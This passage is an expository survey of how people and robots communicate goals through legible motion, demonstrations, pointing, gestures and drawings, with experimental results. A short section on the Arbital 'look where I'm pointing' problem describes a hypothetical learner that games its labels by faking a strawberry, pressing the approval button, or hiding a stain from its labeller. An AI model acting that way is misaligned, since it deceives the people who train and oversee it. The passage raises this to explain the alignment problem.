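The calculation follows *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), which developed it so that a robot, as the sender, could make its goals clear to a person, the receiver. The paper calls a motion legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it is what an observer who already knew the goal would expect. The direct reach for mug A is predictable and the detour is legible. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) had already tested this kind of conflict between the two properties in experiments.

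Their formula spells out the extra cost. $C$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from the current position $Q$ to goal $G$, and $V_G(S)$ is the lowest cost of getting there from the start:

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto \exp\big(-[\,C + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\,]\big)\,P(G)$$

To plan a legible movement, the robot starts with the most efficient path and adjusts it step by step so that the formula gives the true goal a higher probability along the way, with the early part of the path counting most. This process produces exaggerated movements without anyone programming them in. Exaggeration doesn't help with every goal, however. If three objects stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct one, because veering to either side suggests that the robot is heading for the object on that side.

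With two goals, the adjustment can go on forever, making the path swing wider and wider. Real observers would eventually decide that the robot had broken down or had some other goal, so Dragan and Srinivasa cap the path's cost.

In an online experiment, 432 people watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewards fast, correct answers, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of movement accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

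The weak point was the cost function, which has to match what the observer thinks is efficient. An observer who already expects a wide swing learns little from seeing one. Other viewers found the direct path closer to their expectations for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

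A second study, with 320 participants and only the dot, varied the cap. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path and guessed the goal. They were more confident at a cap of 40 than with the direct path or a cap of 320. At 320, they were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) had reported the same loss of confidence. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found signs that predictable and legible motion improved performance on a shared physical task with a robot and increased people's trust.

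### Doing a task and showing it

People also change how they act when someone is trying to learn from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a sender who imagines an observer using inverse reinforcement learning and picks the path $j$ that would lead that observer to the true reward function $R$:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

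This is the sender from the Rational Speech Acts model, choosing paths instead of words, and $\alpha$ again measures how reliably she picks the best one. Suppose she can reach directly, swing wide on A's side or swing wide on B's side. If she wants A and $\alpha$ is 2, she swings wide on A's side about 75 per cent of the time. The formula has no term for effort, so it also predicts that people will repeat informative movements when extra steps take little effort.

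To test the model, Ho and colleagues had 59 people move across a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. One of the goals could be reached by going right and then up, or up and then right, but going right first could also lead to a goal in the lower right corner. Those showing the goal to a partner took the more distinctive route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. They did this even though entering the goal square would have revealed the goal anyway.

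A reward function takes more work to show than a destination. In the second experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty for stepping on it, which makes eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were only doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while those who were showing wandered over several safe colours and looped between them, returning to a tile 1.38 times per round compared with 0.10 for the other group. The two groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which did not take teaching into account, also recovered the reward functions better from the showing group.

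In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) gave new participants the recorded paths from the tile task and asked them to judge which colours were safe. Paths from people who were showing raised the odds of a correct judgement by about half, enough to take an observer who would otherwise be right 70 per cent of the time to about 78 per cent. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by about another 14 per cent.

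People also take risks to inform a partner. In a further experiment, 80 people crossed a grid with green tiles that sometimes carried them over the next square. "Strong" green tiles worked three times in four and "weak" ones one time in four. Players lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile. Those who had to show a partner which kind of green tile they had made more jumps, and a larger share of their jumps could have landed them on red. Risky jumps make sense if the partner thinks about intentions, because few people would try to jump a red tile unless they expected to clear it. Even a failed jump then suggests that the green tile is strong. These demonstrations more than doubled the odds that observers judged the tiles correctly, though this time it made no difference whether observers knew that someone was trying to inform them.

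### What a demonstration carries

Demonstrations are good for showing how to perform an action, which is tedious to describe in words. Someone who shows a child how to tie a shoe slows down, exaggerates, pauses and repeats the important movements, and Ho and colleagues argue that these changes help the child tell essential steps from incidental ones. Timing can also carry information. In *Understanding distal goals from proximal communicative actions* (2021), people watched an object move towards a visible end point and used its speed to work out which of two hidden places it would go to next. In *When is ostensive communication used for joint action?* (2021), most participants broke a placing action into extra small movements to draw a partner's attention to one category of object.

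The receiver still has to decide what a change in the way the demonstrator moves means. If the person pours milk slowly, the robot may need to pour slowly too, or the person may only be giving it time to watch. Force is harder to observe than speed, since a camera shows where a hand goes but not how tightly it grips. If the robot's arm has force sensors, the robot can measure force while the person moves the arm through the task.

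A robot can see the order of steps in a demonstration more easily than it can tell whether the order matters. Three independent steps can be done in six orders. If the robot doesn't know in advance which order might be required, a single demonstration is no evidence that order matters, because the robot was equally likely to see that order either way. If the demonstrator would otherwise choose an order at random each time, and the robot began with even odds that order mattered, a second demonstration in the same order raises that probability to 6/7, or 86 per cent. If the demonstrator always follows the same order out of habit, the robot can't learn from repeats whether another order would work.

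Conditions and exceptions are hard to convey by demonstration because each demonstration shows only one case. If the right cupboard depends on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dishwasher is running, covering every combination takes eight demonstrations, while one sentence can state the rule. Prohibitions are even harder to convey because the receiver has to learn from something that doesn't happen.

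*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches a person take a paved path and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, she would still take the path half the time, so a robot that starts from even odds should assign a probability of only two-thirds to the grass being off limits.

Not seeing someone do something is weaker evidence that it is forbidden if they were unlikely to do it anyway. Suppose one of the eight mugs belongs to a guest and must stay on the shelf, and the person would otherwise pick it one time in eight. The robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the mug is off limits. Seeing her take a different mug once raises this to only 53 per cent, and it takes 17 such choices to pass 90 per cent. She could also reach for the guest's mug, stop, and pull her hand back. That works if the robot realises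 she is teaching, but otherwise it may look as if she changed her mind.

### Should the receiver assume that the sender is teaching?

A receiver that knows the sender is teaching can draw stronger conclusions. If the robot knows that the person chooses her reaches as in the showing model, with $\alpha$ = 2, the detour raises its belief in mug A to 0.98 instead of 0.88. In the grass example, a person who was teaching and knew that grass was fine would walk on it to show that. When she takes the path, a robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain that grass is forbidden. The robot has no basis for that certainty if she was just walking to the gate.

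Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Write $U(\text{sender}, \text{receiver})$ for how well the two do together. A literal receiver assumes that the sender is only doing the task:

$$U(\text{teaching}, \text{assumes teaching}) \ge U(\text{teaching}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{doing}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{doing}, \text{assumes teaching})$$

The outer two steps hold because each receiver responds as well as possible to the sender it assumes. The middle step holds because a teacher adapts to a literal receiver and does at least as well with it as someone who isn't teaching. The proof ranks the two mistakes but doesn't show which receiver does better overall, since that also depends on how many senders teach.

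When Milli and Dragan ran both receivers on the human demonstrations from the tile task, the literal receiver did better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference for those people wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people who try to teach don't all behave as the teaching model expects. That model described only 70 per cent of them better than the ordinary model did. In simulations with that mix, the accuracy of the receiver that assumed teaching fell by about ten points to 90 per cent, while the literal receiver's hardly changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the receiver that assumed teaching was still the more accurate of the two in those simulations.

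Giving the robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help either. A model can predict better by getting the frequency of unmistakable actions right, which doesn't help the robot interpret ambiguous ones. Milli and Dragan suggest that it may be better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) defend the teaching assumption with a case in which a literal robot can't be corrected. A person and a robot are building a four-block shape and have stacked two blocks. The person adds the third block and the robot adds the fourth. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and a tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2.

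If the person wants the wide shape, she puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do that half the time, so the literal robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to one-third, and the robot puts the last block on top. Had she put hers on top instead, the robot would have added the side block, so she gets the tall shape either way. More generally, a literal robot's belief in the wide shape can't rise above $2b/(1+b)$, where $b$ is its starting belief, however reliably the person acts. When $b$ is below one-third, that limit is below one-half.

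A robot that assumes a person is teaching it reasons that, if she wanted the tall shape, she would have put her block on top, since that takes no extra effort and removes all doubt. It therefore concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and signalling takes no extra effort. Their proof doesn't cover the detour to mug A, which adds a unit of effort.

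The table shows how often the pair builds the right shape if a fifth of people want the wide one.

| Sender | Literal robot | Robot that assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Only doing the task | 80% | 60% |
| Teaching | 80% | 100% |

In this example, the robot that assumes teaching is right more often than the literal robot if more than half of senders teach. If 70 per cent teach, it would be right 88 per cent of the time. The literal robot is right 80 per cent of the time, but people who want the wide shape never get it. Lazarski and Fisac regard this loss of control as the stronger objection, and argue that the teaching assumption makes a robot more responsive to people even when its model of them is inaccurate. The assumption changes the outcome here, for better or worse, only when the robot's starting belief in the wide shape is below one-third, so the two robots would have made the same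 moves if they had started with a belief of one-half in each shape.

The result also requires a very consistent sender. With a starting belief of 0.2 and a moderately reliable imagined robot, their formulas give the wide shape a probability of 0.71 if the person's $\beta$ is 5, but only 0.31 if $\beta$ is 1, which is no better than the literal ceiling. They tested the method in simulation, without human participants, so their result doesn't overturn what Milli and Dragan found with real demonstrations.

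A receiver can also try to infer whether the sender is teaching. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that did this while learning the reward function, and it rated the showing paths as more deliberate than the others. But the sender can often remove the doubt by saying "watch this". Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study by Butler and Markman in which an experimenter put a block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds who first heard "Look, watch this" later tried harder to pick up paperclips with similar blocks than children who saw the same action without the remark. None of the new blocks was magnetic, so a sender who announces a lesson should choose a typical example.

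## Pointing at things and places

The sender can point by raising a hand, without doing the task herself or having a word for the thing she means. But pointing conveys much less than a demonstration, so the receiver has to infer more of the goal. A pointing hand gives only a direction that starts at the sender's body. A mark on an image, such as a circle drawn on the robot's camera view, gives only a region of the picture.

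Even the direction of a point depends on a shared way of reading the gesture. Cooperrider (2020), in *Fifteen ways of looking at a pointing gesture*, quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that people show someone the way by pointing where he should go and not in the opposite direction. Wittgenstein thought it was human nature to understand a pointing finger this way, but a robot has to learn this or have it built in.

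### What a point leaves open

Suppose the person points across the kitchen at the shelf. The line from her finger passes just over a sugar bowl, meets the small blue mug and continues to the wall. Even if the robot decides she is pointing at the mug, it still doesn't know whether she means the whole mug, the chip in its rim, its colour, or the place where it stands, perhaps because she wants the robot to put something else there.

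*Pointing and reference reconsidered* uses pointing experiments to argue that a gesture alone can't determine what "this" refers to, although theories of language have often assumed that it can. The paper models a pointing gesture as a cone instead of a line, and uses a rule of thumb to work out the referent from the cone.

Pointing at an object also leaves open what to do with it. If the person has just sat down with the coffee pot, a point at the mug means "bring it here". If the robot is standing at the sink with a sponge, the same point means "wash it". If the robot's elbow is about to knock the mug off the shelf, it means "careful". Her hand may look the same all three times, so the robot has to rely on what they both know about the situation.

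Suppose a robot assigns an 80 per cent probability to a woman wanting a mug to drink from and 20 per cent to her wanting one washed. She points at a mug with old coffee in the bottom. Someone who wanted a drink might choose that mug one time in 50, while someone who wanted it washed would always point at it. A robot that can see the coffee therefore raises the probability of "wash it" from 20 to 93 per cent. If its camera is too low to see into the mug, the mug looks like the others. The probability that she wants a drink then stays at 80 per cent, and the robot hands her the dirty mug, a mistake she could have prevented by saying "wash that" as she pointed.

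People point for reasons other than making requests. Psychologists who study infants call pointing imperative when the child wants an adult to do something, and declarative when the child wants to direct the adult's attention for some other reason. They disagree about that reason. Some describe it as getting attention for its own sake, while Michael Tomasello has described it as sharing feelings and experiences. In a 2006 study, Ulf Liszkowski, Tomasello and colleagues found that infants of 12 and 18 months also point to inform, by showing an adult where a misplaced object is. The person in the kitchen does the same when the robot is searching the shelf for a mug and she points to the dishwasher to show that the mug is there, but a robot that treated this as an order might start the dishwasher.

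### Distance and crowding

A small error in angle becomes a larger error in position as the target gets further away. If the target is at distance $d$ and the pointing line is off by an angle $\theta$, it misses by

$$m = d \tan\theta$$

Pointing 10 degrees off target misses by 0.18 m at a distance of 1 m and 0.71 m at 4 m. This matters more when objects are close together. Suppose the eight mugs are in a row, 12 cm apart centre to centre, and the line passes through the fourth. The table shows how many mugs the person could have meant if her pointing may be off by up to 3 or 10 degrees to either side.

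| Distance | Miss at 3° | Mugs still possible | Miss at 10° | Mugs still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.05 m | 1 | 0.18 m | 3 |
| 2 m | 0.10 m | 1 | 0.35 m | 5 |
| 4 m | 0.21 m | 3 | 0.71 m | 8 |

At 4 m, a 10-degree pointing error makes the gesture nearly useless for choosing a mug, though it still identifies the shelf. With a 3-degree error, adding "that blue one" would be enough if blue and white mugs alternate and the pointing line passes through a blue one.

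People's error in interpreting pointing gestures may be closer to 3 degrees than to 10. Researchers had claimed that people are poor at telling which distant thing someone is pointing at. *Accuracy in detecting referents of pointing gestures unaccompanied by language* (Bangerter and Oppenheimer, 2006) tested this with pairs who sat side by side. One partner pointed at one of 70 targets in a horizontal or vertical line, and the other guessed which. The guesses had a bias of about 3 degrees, substantially less than earlier work had found. However, bias is the average error in one direction, so single guesses can be further out. *Spatial (Mis-)Interpretation of Pointing Gestures to Distal Referents* (Herbort, 2015) adds that several such studies placed all the possible targets at a single distance from the pointer. Each gesture could therefore indicate only one location, so these studies don't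 show how observers would choose between a near object and a far one.

The sender and the receiver may also disagree about where the line starts. Suppose the person lines up her fingertip with the mug, so that her line runs from her eye through her fingertip, while the robot draws the line from her shoulder through her fingertip. If her eyes are 20 cm above her shoulder, her fingertip is 70 cm in front of her and the mug is at eye level, the robot's line passes 9 cm above the mug when it is 1 m away from her and 94 cm above it when it is 4 m away.

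A sender who can reach the mug can avoid the problem by moving it. In *Pointing and Describing in Referential Communication*, Bangerter and Chevalley describe Clark's distinction between pointing, which moves the receiver's gaze to the thing, and placing, which moves the thing into the receiver's view. If the sender puts the dirty mug down beside the sink, the receiver will have little doubt about which mug she means.

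### When people point and when they describe

People seem to know roughly when pointing will work. In *Using Pointing and Describing to Achieve Joint Focus of Attention in Dialogue*, pairs identified targets in arrays that both partners could see. The arrays were at arm's length or up to 100 cm further away, and only some pairs could point. The closer the array, the more people relied on pointing and the less on language. Pointing mainly replaced descriptions of location, which suggests that people used it to direct their partner to a region.

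Bangerter and Chevalley varied the crowding instead of the distance. They seated 24 French-speaking pairs side by side in front of boards holding between 8 and 37 portrait photos. One partner had to get the other to identify four people on each board. A clear panel stopped them from touching the photos. For half the pairs, a wooden partition also hid the partners from each other, though both could still see the photos.

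Partners who could see each other made 7.4 full pointing gestures, with the elbow off the table, per 100 words on the 8-photo boards and 3.6 on the 37-photo boards. They also used more words on the 37-photo boards, so the lower rate doesn't mean that they pointed half as often. Pairs who couldn't see each other never averaged more than about 0.3, which is good evidence that people make these gestures for their partners. Smaller gestures, with the elbow on the table, were rare and about equally common whether or not the partner could see them, so a robot shouldn't treat every forearm movement as a message.

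Pointing also saved words. Pairs who could see each other needed fewer words per target, and among those 12 pairs, the ones who pointed more talked less (a correlation of −0.81). Seeing where their partner was looking may also have helped. On one 37-photo board, a pair who could see each other found a woman called Rachel by pointing and mentioning the blonde woman next to her, who had a blue background. A pair who couldn't see each other first described the neighbour's raised head and laugh, then Rachel's face, background and smile.

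In the visible pair's exchange, the gesture narrowed the search to part of the board and the words picked out one photo there. People point less when pointing is likely to fail, as *How to point and to interpret pointing gestures* (Herbort, 2016) also notes. The person in the kitchen can likewise point at a nearby mug but describe one at the far end of the room.

### How well systems follow a phrase and a point

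In recent tests, a model gets a short phrase and a scene with a person pointing, and must draw a box around the object the person means. The box commonly counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the space the two cover together. This is fairly lenient, since a box of the right size can be a third of its width to one side and still pass.

Mane, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Ges3ViG*, built the ImputeRefer dataset by adding computer-generated people to 3D scans of 707 indoor scenes. Each figure points at a target, and a language model wrote the accompanying phrases, which average about ten words. The figures point from an average of 2.31 m away, with a random error of up to 9 degrees. At that distance, the largest error misses by 0.37 m. That hardly matters for a sofa, but on the mug shelf it leaves three mugs on each side of the line as possible targets.

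Their model, also called Ges3ViG, takes the pointing direction from a straight line between shoulder and fingertip. In *GVT3D*, Shah, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) replaced this line with a direction learned from the positions of the arm's joints, because people rarely point with a perfectly straight arm. Their model also processes the gesture, the words and the scene together before it scores the objects. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes on ImputeRefer's scenes. For the last column, the researchers replaced every phrase with "this one" or "this object".

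| Model | Words and a point | Words only | "This one" and a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ges3ViG | 58.7 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| GVT3D | 66.7 | 29.0 | 59.3 |
| GVT3D, where the scene has several objects of the target's kind | 65.2 | 22.2 | 58.4 |
| M3DRef-CLIP, a model built for words alone | – | 49.8 | – |

GVT3D, which uses a pointing gesture as well as a description, scores 17 points higher than M3DRef-CLIP, which uses only the description, although some of that gain may come from other differences between the models. When the only words are "this one", GVT3D still scores higher than M3DRef-CLIP does with a full description. Removing the pointing person lowers GVT3D's score by almost 38 points, but this overstates the gesture's contribution, because GVT3D was trained on scenes with a pointing person and does far worse than M3DRef-CLIP without one.

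The direction of the arm is not enough by itself to identify the target. When Mane and colleagues had Ges3ViG choose whichever object lay closest to the pointing line, it was right only 10.2 per cent of the time. Shah and colleagues explain that, in crowded scenes, the object nearest the line is often not the target. GVT3D's accuracy also fell with distance, as the geometry predicts, from about 70 per cent when the person stood within 3.7 m of the target to 57 per cent beyond that. M3DRef-CLIP showed no such decline, so the loss probably comes from the pointing and not from some other difficulty with distant objects.

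Computer-generated people may be easier to interpret than real ones, so Shah and colleagues retrained GVT3D on 80 examples of real people and tested it on a wheeled robot in 30 new scenes. Human judges accepted its choice of object 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for Ges3ViG. In the 16 trials that the robot completed after a correct choice, it stopped an average of 0.79 m from the target, which is close enough to wait beside a chair but not to pick up a mug.

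Islam, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction*, recorded 66 people making 13,990 references to objects for a robot, indoors and outdoors. Afterwards, 63 said they preferred to combine words with gestures, two preferred words alone and nobody preferred gestures alone. The best model tested found the right object about 37 per cent of the time, even though its predicted box had to overlap the correct one by only a quarter. The models were older ones, so the result is better evidence of how untidy natural references are than of what current systems can do.

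*Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can find the object a person is pointing at in pictures from that person's viewpoint, such as a camera in smart glasses would take. About 40 per cent of its 15,338 pictures are real photographs, and the rest are edited or generated. A model receives the picture, the position of the hand and a vague phrase such as "this object", and must draw a box around the object. On the real photographs, people drew a correct box 91.8 per cent of the time, and the best existing model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did so 70.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then had a Qwen3-VL model work out which way the hand points, list what lies along that line, and check each candidate against the phrase, which raised the score to 81.8 per cent. The models tested were mostly small and openly available, so the gap between people and the largest current models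 may be narrower.

On the full mix of pictures, withholding the position of the hand lowered the step-by-step method's score only from 75.6 to 75.0 per cent. The hand apparently stayed in the picture, though, so this result doesn't show that pointing is unnecessary. People given only the picture and the phrase still scored 92.6 per cent, and they could hardly have done that from "this object" without seeing where the hand pointed. Withholding the phrase lowered the method's score more, to 63.9 per cent.

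### Systems that point

A model that answers by drawing a box on an image is also pointing, and the sender can check the box before the robot moves. If the robot outlines the large blue mug and asks "this one?", she can correct it if she meant another. A "yes" confirms only which mug she means, so the robot may still be wrong about what to do with it.

A robot or virtual character with arms can point as people do, but the gesture has to be accurate and look natural enough for people to follow. *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents* (Deichler, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method first published in 2023. A simulated character practises pointing and is rewarded both for moving like a person in a small set of motion recordings and for keeping the angle between its forearm and the target small.

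Thirty-nine people tested the gestures in virtual reality. Each watched the character point and then chose among three balls, the target and two distractors 20 to 40 cm from it. They chose correctly 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. When the character instead replayed a recording of a real person pointing at the nearest available position, they were right 85.6 per cent of the time. They rated the replayed movements as more natural, at an average of 4.0 out of 5 compared with 3.6. With a third method, which learned only to reproduce recorded movement, they chose the right ball 45.9 per cent of the time. Its character sometimes pointed at one place and then drifted to another, and viewers differed over which of the two it meant. One viewer found this quite human, as if the character were unsure. Holding the gesture still therefore seems to matter as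 well as aiming it.

Deichler and colleagues also mention earlier work on legible pointing, which uses the same idea as the detour to mug A. Suppose a robot points from 2 m away at one of two mugs that stand 20 cm apart, and the viewer picks the mug nearer to the perceived line. If the viewer's estimates of the angle are centred on the true angle with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, aiming straight at the intended mug leads to the wrong choice 17 per cent of the time. Aiming 5 cm to the side of it, away from the other mug, lowers this to 8 per cent. If there were a third mug on that side, the same adjustment would make the viewer more likely to pick that one by mistake.

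### Looking at the finger

Training labels are another way of pointing. Someone who labels examples as right or wrong is trying to direct a learning system to a concept, but the system may learn something else that fits the labels. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes this as a problem for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

In its example, the goal is to have a strawberry on a pedestal in front of a webcam. One person puts objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each press ends a chain of events in which the first person puts a strawberry on the pedestal and the second sees it, judges it to be a strawberry and presses the button. The trainers mean the strawberry, but the examples also fit "whatever makes her think it is a strawberry" and "whatever presses the button".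 A system that learned one of those could make a convincing plastic strawberry or build a small robot to press the button.

Later links in the chain can fit the labels even better, because they also account for mistakes. If the second person slips and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, nothing about strawberries explains the label.

The same thing could happen if the person labels 100 mugs to teach the robot what "clean" means and approves three that have a stain she can't see. "Clean" correctly predicts 97 of her labels, and "looks clean to her" predicts all 100. If the robot expects 5 per cent of labels to be slips whichever rule is right, each of the three labels is 19 times as likely under "looks clean to her". Together they favour that rule by 6,859 to 1. A robot that initially thought "clean" was a thousand times more likely would now give "looks clean to her" a probability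 of 87 per cent. The difference might not show in the robot's behaviour until it learned that it could hide a stain from her by turning the mug.

To tell these two rules apart, the robot needs a mug for which they give different answers and a label that doesn't depend on looks. The person could wipe the inside of each mug with a white cloth before she labels it. The resulting labels would count against "looks clean to her" but not against "passes the wipe test". No label of hers can count against "whatever makes her approve", since the label is her approval. An experiment by the robot would make matters worse, because if it hid a stain and she approved the mug, her approval would be further evidence for the wrong rule.

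Arbital discusses several responses. A conservative system would stay as close as possible to the events that people approved in training, even buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. The system could also ask whether the person means strawberries or things that people take for strawberries. It would have to ask in words, or with a detailed description of an imagined case, because trying out a plastic strawberry on the person has the same flaw as hiding the stain.

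A more technical proposal is to restrict the learning algorithm so that the concept can't depend on the system's model of the labeller or on the button. But a capable system might rebuild a model of the labeller inside a very complicated definition of "strawberry", because this would still predict the labels better. Limiting the definition's complexity might prevent that.

These are arguments and proposals, without experimental results. Arbital outlines a test where a simulated labeller makes regular mistakes and the system can somehow press the button itself. The test could introduce new ways of influencing the labeller or the button only after training, to imitate a system that becomes more capable. A system that had learned what a strawberry is would ignore these new options.

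## Drawing, miming and picturing the result

A sender can point at mugs and at places, but she can't point at an arrangement that doesn't exist yet. Suppose she wants a robot to put all eight mugs back on the shelf in a particular order. She could point to each mug and then to its place, but that takes 16 gestures, and the robot has to remember them all. If she draws the shelf as she wants it, the robot can see the whole arrangement at once and check the drawing again as it works.

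### From pencil lines to mugs

Clark and Fischer (2022) build in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* on Clark's idea that a depiction is a scene staged to help someone imagine another scene. They argue that people distinguish three scenes. The base scene is the raw material, such as pencil lines on an envelope. The depiction proper is made up of the features of that material that the sender wants the receiver to treat as a picture. The scene depicted is what the receiver should imagine, such as a tidy shelf. The scenes correspond part by part, so a pencil loop forms a drawn mug, and the drawn mug stands for a real one.

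The receiver has to work out which features of a depiction count. Visitors to Michelangelo's *David* see a man in the shape of the marble but know that the plinth isn't part of the depiction. The robot has to make the same kind of distinction when it looks at the envelope. The printed address isn't part of the picture, and grey pencil doesn't mean grey mugs. The drawn mugs are 2 cm high, but only their relative sizes should apply to the mugs on the shelf. Their order from left to right probably matters. She might want the handles to point the way she drew them, or she might have drawn them that way without thinking.

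Resemblance can't settle these questions. As Clark and Fischer point out, a circle on paper could depict a bicycle wheel, an earring or the earth's path around the sun, so the sender also has to provide a framework for interpreting it. A few words may be enough. If Michelangelo had labelled his statue "Apple picker", viewers would have imagined a different scene. The person's drawing needs a label too, because the same lines could show her goal for the shelf or how it actually looked last night.

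People can be quick to decide what to ignore. In a conversation that Clark and Fischer describe, a robot said "Cheers!" to three Danish adults, and one of them answered "Cheers" and lifted her glass. She responded as if a companion had spoken, and ignored the fact that the robot had no arms to raise a glass with.

### Gesture and mime

A picture of a finished shelf doesn't show how to build it. Iconic gestures, which resemble what they stand for, can show movement as well as shape. Stanford gives Clark's example of a film director explaining why a shoot in New York had stopped for some nesting birds. "In L.A., they would have –", he said, then finished the sentence by aiming a finger at imaginary falcons and making the sound of a gun being cocked. In *Performing depictions in everyday discourse* (2017), a talk abstract from the Centre for Linguistic Theory and Studies in Probability, Clark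 argues that people choose depictions for things they could not communicate with language or pointing.

Suppose the person wants the robot to pour milk slowly. The word "slowly" doesn't specify a speed, but she can show one by tipping an imaginary jug through a quarter turn in four seconds. As with a demonstration, the robot can't be sure that the speed is part of the instruction, and she has to get the speed right herself.

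Gestures are less useful when the receiver only has to choose between a few kinds of thing. If small mugs are 7 cm wide and large ones 10 cm, she can ask for a small one by holding her hands 7 cm apart. But if the gap varies around that width with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, a robot that picks the nearer size will bring a large mug 16 per cent of the time. The word "small" would have avoided that. The gesture is more useful when she wants a gap of roughly that width between two mugs and has no word for it. (If the two agents repeat a gesture often enough, it can also turn into shorthand.)

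### What a drawing leaves open

Sketches suit layouts and shapes, where many details matter at once and each would need its own phrase. For example, eight mugs can stand in eight places in 40,320 orders, and a sketch that shows each mug's size, shading and chips specifies one of them. A spoken list from left to right would need 21 words, three for every mug except the last, and still wouldn't give the gaps between the mugs.

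A sketch shows only one arrangement, which is a problem when the person would accept others. Suppose she only wants the four blue mugs on the left half of the shelf and the four white ones on the right, so that 576 orders would satisfy her. If the mugs start in a random order, on average seven will be out of their drawn places but only four will be on the wrong side. A robot that copies the sketch will therefore do a lot of unnecessary work. The sketch also doesn't show where a ninth mug should go if she buys one.

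A drawing can't express "any blue mug" by itself, although the receiver may read it that way. Csibra and Shamsudheen (2015), in *Nonverbal Generics*, a review of research on communication with infants, argue that infants interpret objects as symbols of their kinds. A robot could likewise take a drawn mug to mean mugs in general. Drawing roughly helps a little, since a loose round outline could be an apple or an orange, which is enough if the person wants any fruit moved. But this works only for things that look alike, and no outline can include every mug that belongs to the household while excluding a guest's identical one.

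Negation is even harder to draw. If the sketch shows the lower shelf empty, the person may want nothing there, or she may not care what goes there and have drawn only the part that matters to her. Similarly, if she draws an undamaged small blue mug at the left end and the real one is in the dishwasher, the robot can see where the mug belongs but not whether the chipped small blue mug may stand there instead. She will certainly draw a whole mug if she objects to chipped ones, but she will probably draw one even if she doesn't mind them, say 95 per cent of the time, because that is how people draw mugs. The sketch therefore raises the robot's estimate of the probability that she objects from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent.

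She could draw a chipped mug and put a cross through it. The cross is a symbol, and it works only because both agents know what it means. Conditions such as "only if the dishwasher is running" are as hard to draw as they are to demonstrate, because each drawing shows only one case.

### How much detail to draw

How much detail a drawing needs depends on what the receiver might confuse with the target. Fan, Hawkins, Wu and Goodman tested this in *Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication* (2020). They paired people online and showed both partners the same four objects in different positions. One partner drew one of the objects and the other had to pick it out. In some rounds all four objects belonged to the same category, and in others each came from a different one. When the categories differed, the drawers used fewer strokes and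 less ink and finished sooner, and their partners still identified the objects with high accuracy.

The Rational Speech Acts model predicts the same behaviour if drawings replace words. A detail that halves the number of objects a drawing fits adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the sender's utility. Suppose the effort of drawing each detail subtracts 0.2. Showing a mug's size, its colour and whether it has a chip picks it out from the eight mugs, for a net gain of 1.48. If the shelf instead holds a mug, a jug, a plate and a bowl, a bare outline already identifies the mug, and the same three details would only lower the sender's utility by 0.6.

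A pragmatic robot can infer something about a person's goals from unnecessary detail in her drawing. If she shades the mug blue even though it is the only mug on the shelf, she may have had another reason to show the colour. Perhaps she would want a blue one if she sent the robot to the shop. This inference fails if she added the colour only because she enjoys drawing.

### Photos, drawings and words as goals

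Robotics researchers have used pictures as goals for years, most often a photo of the finished scene. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) point out that someone usually has to do the task before they can take that photo, which defeats the purpose of having a robot. They tried photos from the internet, hand drawings and short phrases instead.

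Their method uses an existing image model without training it on the robot's tasks. The model, $\psi$, turns each picture into a list of numbers. The sender supplies a picture from before the task, $G_0$, and one from after it, $G_f$, such as a closed microwave and an open one. The system compares the change between them with the change between the robot's first view, $X_0$, and its current view, $X_t$:

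$$\text{similarity} = \cos\big(\psi(X_t) - \psi(X_0),\ \psi(G_f) - \psi(G_0)\big)$$

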